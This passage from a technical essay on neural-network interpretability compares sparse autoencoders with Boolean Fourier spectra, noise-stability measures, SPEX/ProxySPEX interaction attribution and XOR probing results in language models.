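The same paper proves that an efficient sparse dictionary is unique if the features combine in enough ways. For every combination of the maximum number of features, their magnitudes must vary too much to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. If two or more features can be active together, a network with n binary inputs can never meet this condition exactly, because it has at most 2ⁿ activation vectors, and finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines. The corner code is possible because this condition fails.

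The square also shows why agreement between runs isn't enough, since SAEs trained on it could find the same four corners every time. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) tested how well agreement between SAEs tracks recovery of the true features, using synthetic data with 512 known features. Similarity between two SAEs' latents correlated at 0.625 with similarity to the true features, but up to about 15 latents per SAE closely matched latents in the other SAE without matching any true feature.

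Random baselines are another check. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them:

| Measure | Fully trained | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores can't show that an SAE has found the right directions, but they also don't show that trained directions are random. In one of the baselines, each decoder direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so a direction that began at right angles to a feature could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. The title of *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) points to a related problem, that SAEs can produce interpretable latents for a model that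 has learned nothing.

Individual latents can also be misleading. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each latent into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. For the remaining candidates they analysed, a language model wrote counterexamples: non-reasoning text that activated the latent and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. No latent passed every test.

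Ma and colleagues trace this to the L1 penalty. In their model, reasoning text always activates one cue direction and spreads the rest of its signal over many others. With λ = 0.5, the penalty shrinks a cue of size 1 to 0.75. If the rest of the signal has a total mean square of 1 and is spread over 100 directions, their theorem implies that at most 1.4% of its energy survives. The penalty preserves more of the cue because the cue is concentrated in one direction, and this happens even when the dictionary contains every direction needed.

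*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) estimates how many of the latents it selects are false discoveries. The method gives each latent a decoy, or *knockoff*, that has the same correlations with the other latents but no link of its own to the labels, and selects latents that predict the labels much better than their decoys. Among the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M, it selected 129 as related to film-review sentiment, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries. A real latent can fail the test because another carries the same information, or because 4,096 sentences are too few to detect its link to the labels, so Enkhbayar overstates the result by calling the other 75% noise or spurious correlation. The guarantee on false discoveries also assumes that the latents are Gaussian, but SAE latents are never negative and many are usually zero.

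A plain probe seems to be better than a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for finding a property that already has labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that SAEs do worse than logistic-regression probes on language models, and they reproduce the gap on their own benchmark, where the features are known. The gap is partly due to SAEs being trained without the labels.

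### Adding products of latents

An ordinary SAE adds up its latents' contributions, so it can represent an interaction only by giving it its own latent. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) also lets the decoder use products of two or three latents. If "star" and "coffee" are both active, their product can add a direction for "Starbucks" that neither latent adds alone. The encoder stays the same, and the products share a small set of directions, so they add only about 3% to the SAE's parameters for GPT-2 Small.

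In Boolean terms, the decoder gains terms of degree 2 and 3 in the latents. Consider a layer that stores x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ on three separate axes. With latents b₁ and b₂ that are 1 when the corresponding bit is +1 and 0 otherwise,

x₁x₂ = 1 − 2b₁ − 2b₂ + 4b₁b₂,

so a decoder with products can rebuild the whole layer from two latents, each with a purity of 1. An ordinary SAE needs at least three. For n bits and all their parities, the comparison is n latents against 2ⁿ − 1.

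But this layer's four activation vectors are the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and each of the three stored quantities is the product of the other two, so the activations don't show which two are the input bits and which is their XOR. PolySAE could equally well use x₁ and x₁x₂ as its latents and treat x₂ as the interaction. A spectrum doesn't have this problem, because it starts from the inputs. Products also make the factored description possible, but using one latent per corner still keeps fewer latents active.

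Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four language models and three kinds of SAE. When a probe could use only one latent, PolySAE raised the average F1 score by about 8 points. For TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, the score rose from 67.1 to 77.9. With five latents, that advantage on GPT-2 Small shrank to about 2 points, and on Gemma-2-2B the ordinary TopK SAE scored 7 points higher than PolySAE. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from concentrating information in single latents.

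The strength of a learned interaction had almost no correlation with how often the two latents occurred together (0.06, against 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary latents). A language model rated 8,550 of 70,000 tested pairs, or 12%, as highly interpretable combinations. These results suggest that the products reflect more than co-occurrence. A network trained on a known Boolean formula would allow a stricter test, since the right products would be known in advance.

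Even a perfect decoder describes only the layer's activations, and later layers can combine features differently. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes keeping or removing the contributions of subsets of latents and measuring the change in the model's behaviour. Each subset is a point on a Boolean cube, so if the latents' effects add up, this change has no Fourier weight above degree 1.

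### What each method recovers from the same layer

Spectra and sparse autoencoders can be compared directly on the three-unit network that computes x₁x₂x₃. Its layer has only four activation vectors, (6, 4, 2), (4, 2, 0), (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0), one for each possible number of +1s. If the constant b is zero, the exact code with the lowest sparsity penalty gives each non-zero vector its own latent, by the same distance argument as for the square. ReLU encoders can compute these latents. For example, ReLU(A − 2B) is active only when exactly one bit is +1.

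| Latent is active when | Share of inputs | Share of variance on x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| All three bits are +1 | 12.5% | 14.3% |
| Exactly two are +1 | 37.5% | 60% |
| Exactly one is +1 | 37.5% | 60% |

Each latent has the highest purity its firing rate allows, but none of them is the parity, which is +1 when either the first or the third latent is active. The unit spectra describe a plain counter (A), a counter with mild interactions (B) and a three-way AND (C), which has 57% of its variance on interactions. None of the three resembles the parity. A linear probe detects the parity perfectly, but only if someone chooses to test for it. The SAE needs no labels or knowledge of the input bits, and it finds the count, which the network uses to compute its answer.

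On balanced bits, spectra identify bits and parities, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) tend to identify particular combinations of bits. SAEs are better suited to features that are rare overall but fairly frequent compared with other features, and that often occur separately. The synthetic studies report their successes on such features. Uniform spectra work worst on them because the inputs that matter almost never occur in a uniform sample.

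## Can the measures be applied to language models?

The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. We could number the tokens and write each number in binary, using sixteen bits for up to 65,536 tokens, but the numbering is arbitrary, so the parity of the third bit of one token and the ninth bit of another would mean nothing. The words of a text also depend on one another, whereas the bits of a uniform random string are independent. Almost no random string of tokens is language, so a spectrum computed on random strings would mainly describe how the model responds to gibberish.

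### Four substitutes for the cube

The closest substitute is to mask words in a single prompt. Bit i is +1 if word i stays and −1 if a placeholder token replaces it. The 2ⁿ masked versions of an n-word prompt form a Boolean cube, and masking each word independently with probability 1/2 gives the uniform distribution, so all the earlier formulas hold exactly. But the spectrum then describes only how the model responds to damaged versions of one prompt. In a 300-word review, uniform masking nearly always replaces between 124 and 176 words. The versions most like real text, with fewer than 30 words masked, almost never occur.

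A second approach replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary. If every position draws its token independently, a function of the tokens still splits into orthogonal parts, one for each set of positions, and influence and noise stability can still be defined. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the part for one pair of positions is a table with about 2.5 billion entries instead of a single coefficient. Researchers therefore estimate influence directly, usually by taking a real sentence and replacing one token at a time. This keeps the rest of the sentence natural, but the words in real sentences are correlated, so the independence condition no longer holds.

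Noise can also be added to the *embeddings*, the vectors that the model converts tokens into before the first layer. If the inputs were independent standard Gaussians, products of Hermite polynomials (1, x, (x² − 1)/√2 and so on) would replace parities, and the stability formula would keep its form. But a high degree would no longer imply interaction between inputs, because a cubic polynomial in one coordinate has degree 3. Real embeddings are a finite set of points rather than Gaussian, and a noisy embedding generally matches no token.

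Finally, a researcher can write versions of a sentence that switch chosen concepts, such as negation and past tense, on and off. Each concept is then an input bit that means the same thing in every sentence, unlike a mask bit. If all 2ᵏ combinations of k concepts occur equally often, the parities of the concepts are orthonormal. But the researcher has to choose the concepts beforehand, as with a linear probe, and adding a negation also makes the sentence longer.

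### What happens when the inputs are correlated?

The formulas rely on the parities being orthogonal, and the usual proof of this may not hold for real data. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) gives the proof, which splits the average of a product of bits into a product of single-bit averages. That step requires the bits to be independent, and the averages are zero only if the bits are balanced.

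Unbalanced bits are easy to correct for if they are independent. Subtracting each bit's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives new variables whose products are orthonormal.

Correlation between input bits causes a bigger problem. Suppose two balanced bits agree 90% of the time, so that their correlation is 0.8. A unit that copies x₁ and ignores x₂ then also has a correlation of 0.8 with x₂. Its squared correlations with the parities add up to 1.64, although its mean square is 1. The correlations also no longer equal the coefficients of the unit's polynomial, as they do on uniform bits, because the polynomial is still x₁ and its coefficient on x₂ is 0.

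Mean degree breaks down as well:

| Unit | Correlation of the bits | Variance | Total influence | Total influence ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.8 | 3.6 | 2 | 0.56 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |

Neither unit contains any interaction, yet one appears to have a mean degree below 1, which is impossible, and the other appears to combine five bits when only two exist. The ratio is wrong because flipping x₁ while holding x₂ fixed often makes the two bits disagree, which is rare in the data, whereas the variance reflects the actual data.

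We can restore orthogonality by removing from each function whatever the earlier ones predict, but the weights then depend on the order in which we take the functions. For a unit that copies x₂, starting with x₁ puts 64% of the weight on x₁ and 36% on what remains of x₂, while starting with x₂ puts all the weight on x₂. If the two bits always agree, they are indistinguishable on the data, just as x₂x₃ and x₃ are while x₂ is frozen at +1.

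The correlations are also part of what a language model has to learn. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built clones of a text dataset that preserve the interactions between tokens only up to a chosen order. Transformers trained on text learned these interactions in sequence, with their error on low-order ones levelling off while they were still improving on higher-order ones. Networks learn a staircase function in a similar way, but here the degree describes the statistics of the text, not any unit's response.

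### How sensitive are transformers?

Early work on transformers avoided these problems by using plain bit strings. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read their input one token at a time. They measured average sensitivity divided by input length, which is 1 for a full parity and about ½ for a random function. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers had far lower sensitivity than LSTMs. On five-bit strings, about one random LSTM in 30,000 computed the parity, but none of 10 million random transformers did. With standard initial weights, both had low sensitivity and the gap was smaller.

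Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but it ended much lower in the transformers, though both fit the data. On functions of a few bits with 10% of the training labels wrong, transformers generalised almost perfectly and LSTMs overfit. To measure sensitivity on real text, they replaced each word of a film review ten times with a random word and counted how often the predicted sentiment changed. This sensitivity also rose during training.

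In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin proved that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of the input occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. The loss rises steeply around these points, so a small change in the weights makes the fit much worse. They offered this as an explanation for why functions like parity are hard to learn even when suitable weights exist.

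*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) goes further than earlier theory. It proves that for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer has some input string on which flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. The function that copies the first bit has no such string, so the theory predicts that transformers should be unable to learn it. But in the paper's experiments, they learn it at practical input lengths.

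A bias toward low sensitivity can also do harm. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies transformers trained on inputs with random errors and labels computed from the clean inputs. For many functions of a few bits, the best predictor on the noisy inputs is less sensitive than the true function, and transformers tend to learn that predictor instead. For example, if the function is the AND of three bits and each bit flips with probability 0.25, then when all three noisy bits are true, the clean bits are all true only 42% of the time. The best guess is therefore always "false", which has a sensitivity of zero.

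Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, extended the measurements to images and text. For text, they added Gaussian noise to one token's embedding at a time and counted how often the predicted label changed. They chose this over replacing words at random because a random word may be nothing like the original, whereas flipping a bit moves to a neighbouring input. On two tasks that involve judging whether two pieces of text mean the same thing, an LSTM had sensitivities of 0.15 and 0.09, while RoBERTa, a transformer they trained from scratch, had 0.002 and 0.03.

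The noise was large, however. They first normalised the embeddings, which gives the entries a variance of about 1, and then added noise with a variance of 15. A noisy entry then has a correlation of only 0.25 with its original value. Results were similar with a noise variance of 4, which leaves a correlation of about 0.45.

The same paper uses artificial sequences to distinguish low sensitivity from dependence on few tokens. The label could be determined from either a few rare tokens or many common ones, and the researchers varied which option was less sensitive. A one-layer attention model relied on the less sensitive option both times, even when that option involved more tokens. Low sensitivity in a language model is therefore not evidence that the model uses only a few tokens.

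### Noise stability in language models

Haris and colleagues argue that average sensitivity does not show how unevenly language models depend on their input. They measured each token's *geometric influence*, the average size of the output's derivative with respect to that input, in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B on sequences of 256 tokens. The substantial finding is that five to ten tokens, or 2–4% of the sequence, account for at least half of the total influence. They also report that five to ten tokens in each model had at least a tenth of the total each, and contrast this with a limit of 1,024 from Friedgut's theorem. That comparison is uninformative because the sequences have only 256 tokens and, since the influences add up to the total, no more than ten tokens can have a tenth each.

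The first and last tokens were consistently the most influential. Haris and colleagues connect this partly to *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a lot of a model's attention largely because of their position, so some of the concentration may reflect the architecture more than the text's content. Vasudeva and colleagues found nearly uniform sensitivity across positions in RoBERTa, apart from a special token at the start. The two results need not conflict, because the first comes from derivatives in widely used models and the second from label changes under heavy noise in small models trained for a single task. A derivative can also be tiny even where replacing the whole word would change the output.

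Haris and colleagues propose noise stability as a better measure because it disturbs all the inputs together. For Gaussian inputs, they take a random X and its noisy copy Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where Z is fresh noise, and average f(X)f(Y). High stability implies low-degree concentration, and the argument is short. Scale f so that its mean square is 1, and let t be the weight at degree T or above. The factor ρᵏ is at most 1 below degree T and at most ρᵀ from there on, so

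Stab_ρ[f] ≤ (1 − t) + ρᵀt = 1 − t(1 − ρᵀ).

If the stability is at least 1 − δ, it follows that t ≤ δ/(1 − ρᵀ). To guarantee t ≤ ε, we need ρᵀ ≤ 1 − δ/ε. Taking logarithms and dividing by log ρ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

T ≥ log_ρ(1 − δ/ε).

The paper's main text misprints the base of the logarithm as 1/ρ, which makes the right-hand side negative, so the condition rules nothing out. The proof in the appendix has the correct form. With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the correct threshold is 2.1 rather than −2.1, so at most 10% of the weight is at degree 3 or above.

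For a hidden unit, we can tighten the bound by first subtracting the mean activation, which removes the weight at degree 0. If c is the correlation between the unit's activations on X and Y, the same argument then gives t ≤ (ρ − c)/(ρ − ρᵀ) for T above 1. A linear unit has c = ρ, so the bound on its higher-degree weight is correctly zero. Without subtracting the mean, its bound at ρ = 0.9 and T = 3 would be 37%.

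The paper compares two upper bounds on the share of the weight at degree 15 or above:

| Model | Bound from total influence | Bound from noise stability |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 19% | 2% |
| Gemma | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| BERT | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 0.05% |

Stability gives the tighter bound for every model, though nobody measured the true weights. The bounds may also reflect the mean output more than how the models combine tokens. The standard influence bound divides the total influence by 15 times the mean squared output. If the first column uses this bound, GPT-2's total influence is 4.5% of its mean squared output. A function's variance never exceeds its total influence, so at least 95% of GPT-2's mean squared output would come from its constant term. Dividing by the variance instead would remove this ambiguity.

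Some of the paper's results concern the inside of the network. The influence of the input varied a great deal between layers. Gemma-2-2B had one very influential middle layer, and in deep models some layers had very little influence on the output. For a single ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input, Haris and colleagues derive a stability of

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/2π = 1/(2π) + ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + …

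The coefficients of the powers of ρ give the degree weights, with 73% of the variance at degree 1 and 23% at degree 2, the same as for a ReLU unit that sums many independent bits.

They then use the formula's output as the next layer's ρ and find that stability settles at about 0.21 in a deep ReLU network. But a ReLU halves the mean square of its input, so the formula gives ½ even when ρ is 1. Two identical inputs would therefore seem to drift apart, although their activations stay identical at every layer. At least part of the decline comes from shrinking activations, not noise.

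### Does stability help training?

Haris and colleagues also used stability to help train models. For each training input, they make a copy with some tokens replaced at random, and they reward the model for giving similar output probabilities on both. This sped up grokking, the late jump in accuracy. On addition modulo 113, the jump came after about 3,300 iterations instead of 4,500, or 27% sooner. The speed-up on noisy sparse parity was similar.

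On text, the regularised model reached 70% accuracy in 1,000 iterations, compared with 4,000 for the ordinary one. The model had four layers of width 30 and a vocabulary of 500 tokens, and it was trained on 1,000 sequences of 20 tokens. The result is weak evidence about whether the method would help a model of practical size.

Noise measures can also give early warning of grokking, but the direction of change depends on the task. Vasudeva and colleagues found that sensitivity on modular addition began falling around epoch 3,000, while test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800. On sparse parity, Haris and colleagues saw stability fall before the validation loss did. A k-bit parity has a stability of only ρᵏ, so a network must become less stable to learn it. A researcher who doesn't know the target can't tell whether a fall in stability is progress.

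### SPEX: a sparse spectrum over masked words

Sensitivity and stability summarise the spectrum without showing which words interact. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) looks for the individual coefficients instead. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the need for this with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score one word at a time score "never" and "fails" separately, so they do not capture the double negative.

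Suppose the sentiment score is 2 with both words present, −2 with either word alone and 1 with neither. The spectrum over the two mask bits is −0.25 for the mean, 0.25 for each word and 1.75 for the pair. Nearly all the variance comes from the interaction between the two words.

With a thousand words, there are about 8 trillion sets of exactly five, so SPEX can't test them one at a time. It assumes that only a few coefficients are large and chooses its masks to expose them:

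1. Pick eight random patterns of words and run the model on all 256 masks that XOR combinations of these patterns produce. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, each the sum of many coefficients from the full spectrum. Two sets of words fall into the same total if, for each of the eight patterns, their overlaps with it are both odd or both even.
2. Repeat the runs with an extra pattern XORed into every mask. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its set shares an odd number of words with the extra pattern. If a total contains only one large coefficient, the way its sign changes from one extra pattern to the next reveals which set it belongs to.
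3. Do all of this with three independent groups of eight patterns, since sets that collide in one group will usually be separate in another.
4. Subtract each coefficient found from the other totals that include it. This may leave another large coefficient alone in its total, so repeat the search until nothing changes.

SPEX takes the extra patterns from an error-correcting code, which identifies sets of up to five words among n with about 5·log₂ n patterns. Testing each word with its own pattern, where a change of sign would mean the word is in the set, would take n patterns. For sets of fewer than five words, the code's spare patterns help against noise. A prompt of 1,000 words needs about 50 patterns, which means roughly 3 × 256 × 50, or 38,000, runs of the model.

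Kang and colleagues measured how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than the methods that score each word separately. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. But SPEX can fail if the spectrum isn't sparse, and the paper gives no theoretical guarantee.

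It also analysed a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92% of the time. SPEX found a strong interaction between the two uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of this finding. Replacing only "trolley" with a synonym made little difference to the failure rate, but replacing all four words brought it close to zero. This is better evidence than a good fit on random masks, because the altered prompts were complete, readable text.

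### ProxySPEX: boosted trees in place of most model runs

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt take a lot of compute for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number by assuming that when a set of inputs has a large coefficient, its subsets do too. They tested this on twenty examples from each of two tasks, film-review sentiment and image captioning. For each set with one of the largest coefficients, they computed the fraction of the smaller sets left by removing one word (or image patch) that also had one of the largest coefficients. They then averaged these fractions, counting the empty set as 1. If the four largest coefficients are on ∅, {1}, {2} and {1,3}, for instance, only {3} is missing, so {1,3} scores 1/2, the others score 1, and the average is 7/8. In the experiments, the average was consistently above 80%.

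This does not mean that the model builds its larger interactions from smaller ones. If the output rises only when three particular words are all present, the output is an AND of three bits, and an AND has equal-sized coefficients on all eight subsets. The subset rate is then 100%, even though the model responds only to the three words together.

ProxySPEX first runs the model on random masks, typically a few thousand, and then trains *gradient-boosted trees* to predict the outputs. These are small decision trees trained one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees find hierarchical interactions easily because a split on one word makes the next useful split easier to find, much as the first term of a staircase function helps a network learn the second.

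The spectrum of the trees can be calculated exactly, without running the language model again. If a tree splits on word i, and its branches compute a when the word is present and b when it is masked, the tree computes

(a + b)/2 + xᵢ(a − b)/2.

Applying this formula from the leaves upwards gives each tree's full expansion, and adding these expansions gives the proxy's spectrum. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients and, if it helps, re-estimates them by regression on the original runs.

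In tests on DistilBERT (a small text classifier) and CLIP (which matches images with captions), about 200 coefficients predicted the output as well as the full set did, and ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth as many runs. On question answering with Llama models, ProxySPEX still predicted the output better than a linear model of single words, but those tests don't show that the same sparsity or reduction in runs holds for text generation.

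The trees are a poor choice when an interaction is present without any of its subsets. They performed badly in a simulation with ten random five-way parities of this kind. They would also do badly on a language model that computed a pure parity of several words, and one would have to check the fit on new masks to detect the failure.

### Replacing the output with a hidden unit

The masking experiments on prompts with SPEX and ProxySPEX all score the model's output, using a class score, a loss, or the probability of the original answer under masking. Butler and colleagues also mask attention heads instead of words, but they still score the output. Either method could also estimate the spectrum of a hidden unit's activation at a chosen token position, since for a given prompt that activation is also a function of the mask bits, but none of the studies described here does this. Haris and colleagues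 come closest with their influences by layer and attention head, but those are derivatives and don't separate interactions from single-token effects.

Running the model would take no more computation for internal units than for the output, since each run computes every unit's activation. For a 100-word prompt, the largest budget in the ProxySPEX experiments is about 5,300 masks. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each outputs 4,096 numbers per token. Recording these numbers at one token position for all the masks would take about 1.4 gigabytes.

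Fitting the trees would take the most computation. ProxySPEX tries 18 combinations of settings with five-fold cross-validation, which requires 90 fits per function, or nearly 12 million for all 131,072 numbers. SPEX might take less computation here despite needing more runs, because it fixes its masks in advance and can use the same ones for every unit. A researcher interested in a few dozen units could use either.

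Masking causes two problems that matter more for units than for outputs. First, a unit might respond to the placeholder token itself. Its spectrum would then reflect a simple count of the missing words, whatever the unit does on normal text. Repeating the analysis with random words in place of the placeholder would help to detect this. Second, some units fire too rarely to measure well. A unit that fires only when three particular words are present will fire on an eighth of the masks, which is often enough, but one that requires ten will fire only about five times in 5,300 masks.

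Even a perfect spectrum would show only which words drive the unit in one prompt. A unit that detects negation might have its largest coefficient on "never" in one review and on "not" in the next. Averaging the two spectra would be meaningless because their bits stand for different words, so someone would have to notice what the words have in common. Concept pairs avoid this problem because a bit that stands for negation does so in every sentence.

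## Do language models represent XORs of unrelated concepts?

If each input bit stands for a concept that a researcher switches on or off in a sentence, the XOR of two concepts is a parity of degree 2, so probing a layer for that XOR is a spectral test of a language model. The researcher Rohin Shah suggested that models which linearly represent two concepts often represent their XOR as well, even when they have no obvious use for it. In January 2024, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks used this test to challenge Shah's suggestion, but the results supported it.

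### Alice, Bob and "not"

Marks took 1,500 true or false statements about which country a city is in and added the negation of each. Half of these pairs got the prefix "Alice:" and the other half "Bob:". Each sentence had three concept bits: whether it starts with "Alice", whether it contains "not", and whether it is true.

Marks recorded LLaMA-2-13B's activations after layer 14 at the final full stop, trained logistic-regression probes on 80% of the sentences and tested them on the rest. The probes almost perfectly classified sentences by the XOR of "Alice" and "not", meaning whether a sentence contained exactly one of the two words, although it is hard to think of a reason for the model to compute this. XOR probes also worked when the name came at the end, and when random text was followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

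High accuracy on an XOR needs a careful baseline, because a probe that computes OR is right in three cases out of four:

| Has "Alice" | Has "not" | XOR | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | yes |

If a linear probe can read both concepts from a layer, a linear probe can also read their OR, which matches their XOR in three of the four cases. A probe can therefore score 75% on XOR when the four cases are equally common, even if the layer has no XOR direction. Training may not find this probe, because the best logistic fit under those conditions sets every weight to zero. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) embedded two bits in 64 dimensions with a random linear map plus a constant, and their linear probe for whether the bits matched scored 50.1%. So 75% is a strict baseline for Marks's result.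 R² would need no such baseline, since the R² for an XOR is zero if the layer contains only the two separate concepts.

In the first of two controls, Marks separated the negated sentences from the others and subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group. A linear probe could then no longer detect "has not", but it could still read the XOR of "has Alice" and "has not". In spectral terms, the subtraction removes the coefficient on negation and leaves the coefficient on the XOR unchanged.

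The second control shuffled the weights within each of the model's parameter arrays, which erases what the model has learned but keeps the distribution of weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", because each word still has a distinct embedding. They could no longer detect truth, and the XOR probe's accuracy did not exceed 75%. The near-perfect XOR accuracy therefore seems to depend on training.

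Some probes on the shuffled model scored below 50%, probably because of how Marks split a small, balanced dataset. If most of the sentences about India in the training set happen to be true, most of those left for the test set are false, and a probe that has learned to associate "India" with truth does worse than chance. Marks later repeated the experiment with 10,000 inputs to check that such scores disappeared in a larger dataset.

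### Why would XOR directions break probes?

Let a and b be two concepts, written as ±1, and suppose a layer's activation is

h = a·c_a + b·c_b + ab·c_ab + noise,

where the three vectors are perpendicular. A researcher trains a probe for a on sentences where b is always −1. In these sentences ab equals −a, so the two classes differ along c_a − c_ab, and the probe learns that direction. In new sentences where b is always +1, the classes differ along c_a + c_ab. The probe's signal there is the dot product of the two directions,

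(c_a − c_ab)·(c_a + c_ab) = |c_a|² − |c_ab|².

If the XOR has as much variance as the concept, the signal is zero and the probe performs at chance. If the XOR has more, the probe gets most answers backwards. For example, if the concept has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25 in every direction, the accuracies are:

| XOR's variance | Accuracy with b as in training | Accuracy with b changed |
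|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.25 | 98.7% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 79% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.97% | 12% |

When the model represents the XOR more strongly, the probe performs better in training but worse afterwards. This is the same frozen-bit problem as in pointer value retrieval, except that here the probe, rather than the network, fails to distinguish a term from its product with the frozen bit.

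The concept b might be anything that stays constant in the training data, such as the topic or the author. Shah pointed out that researchers already knew holding something constant in training can cause failures later. Marks replied that researchers can balance a dataset against a few suspicious cues, but not against the XORs of every pair of concepts a model represents.

Equal salience can't be the general rule, because probes in practice often do generalise, at least partly. In Marks's data, a probe for truth trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, though transfer from plain to negated statements was much worse.

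### Less salient, but by how much?

Basic concepts seemed more salient than their XOR in LLaMA-2-13B. When Marks ordered the directions in the activations by variance, "has not" appeared along the first and "has Alice" along the third, but their XOR began to appear only around the sixth.

This protects some probes more than others. The formula above assumes equal noise in every direction. If an XOR has a hundredth of the concept's variance and a hundredth of its noise, the two are equally decodable. An unregularised linear discriminant, which weights each direction by its signal relative to the noise, would then rely on both equally and fall to chance when b changed. Regularisation helps because it penalises large weights, and a low-variance direction needs a large weight to have any effect.

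*Compressed Computation* uses this argument to explain Marks's result. In its toy network, ReLU units respond to two sparse features in four ways, depending on the signs of their weights. Combining the four groups of units can produce any Boolean function of the two features. In one example, the squared readout weights on the groups add up to about 46 for a single feature and 267 for the XOR. Typical regularised probes should therefore be more likely to learn the single feature than the XOR, although the paper notes that an L1 penalty can sometimes reverse this.

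### Where could the XORs come from?

One proposal in the discussion of Marks's result was interference. A model might compute a slightly differently when b is present, for instance because attention heads that carry both concepts have to divide their attention between them. Suppose the direction for a is t₋ when b is −1 and t₊ when b is +1. Then

c_a = (t₊ + t₋)/2 and c_ab = (t₊ − t₋)/2,

so any systematic difference between the two directions creates an XOR direction. If they have the same length and are 20 degrees apart, the XOR has about 3% of the concept's variance. That could be enough for a probe to read it perfectly if there is little noise in that direction, and far too little to ruin a regularised probe.

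Another proposal was that models represent XORs because they are useful. If a layer represents a, b and ab, later layers can read any Boolean function of the two concepts linearly, so early layers might compute many combinations before it is clear which ones the text will require. XORs with "not" are especially plausible, since negation reverses truth. The explanation is less convincing for the XOR of "true" and "banana" after random text.

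Marks favoured a third explanation, in which a probe combines many features that the model computes for other reasons. If a model has a feature for a AND b, a probe can combine it with a and b to recover the XOR, because in ±1 notation ab = 4·AND − 1 − a − b. The probe can also average many features that only correlate with the AND. But near-perfect accuracy would take either a large number of such features or a few that track the AND very closely, and Marks found both somewhat surprising for arbitrary concepts.

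In other experiments, a researcher passed random ±1 strings through ten random ReLU networks with skip connections. XORs were readable when the input consisted of many copies of a shorter string, but not when every input bit was independent. The fixed total of R² may explain this. With 1,000 independent bits in 1,000 dimensions, decoding every bit perfectly uses up the whole total. With 50 bits copied twenty times each, the single bits account for only 50, which leaves up to 950 for XORs and larger parities. Trained transformers probably also carry information redundantly, but the shuffled LLaMA may not have had enough redundancy to make XORs readable.

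In Pythia-70m, a much smaller language model, an XOR probe exceeded 75% accuracy only at the last layer and at one training checkpoint, step 16,000. In a test they described as preliminary, another researcher added the Alice and Bob prefixes to Amazon reviews and probed an unnamed model. Probes exceeded 90% for the speaker and for the review's sentiment, but reached at most 75% for their XOR, which is no better than a probe could do by computing OR instead.

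Shah also expected XORs of more concepts to be represented more weakly, whether they come from interference or from useful computation. Marks had worried that if XORs of XORs were represented too, a model would have exponentially more features than anyone thought. For balanced, independent concepts, the fixed total rules this out. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so at most 100 such concepts could be perfectly decodable along with all their pairwise XORs, and at most 12 along with XORs of every size. Marks varied only three concepts, well within both limits. Rare concepts are less restricted, because a probe can classify them accurately with a low R².

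### Truth and negation in newer models

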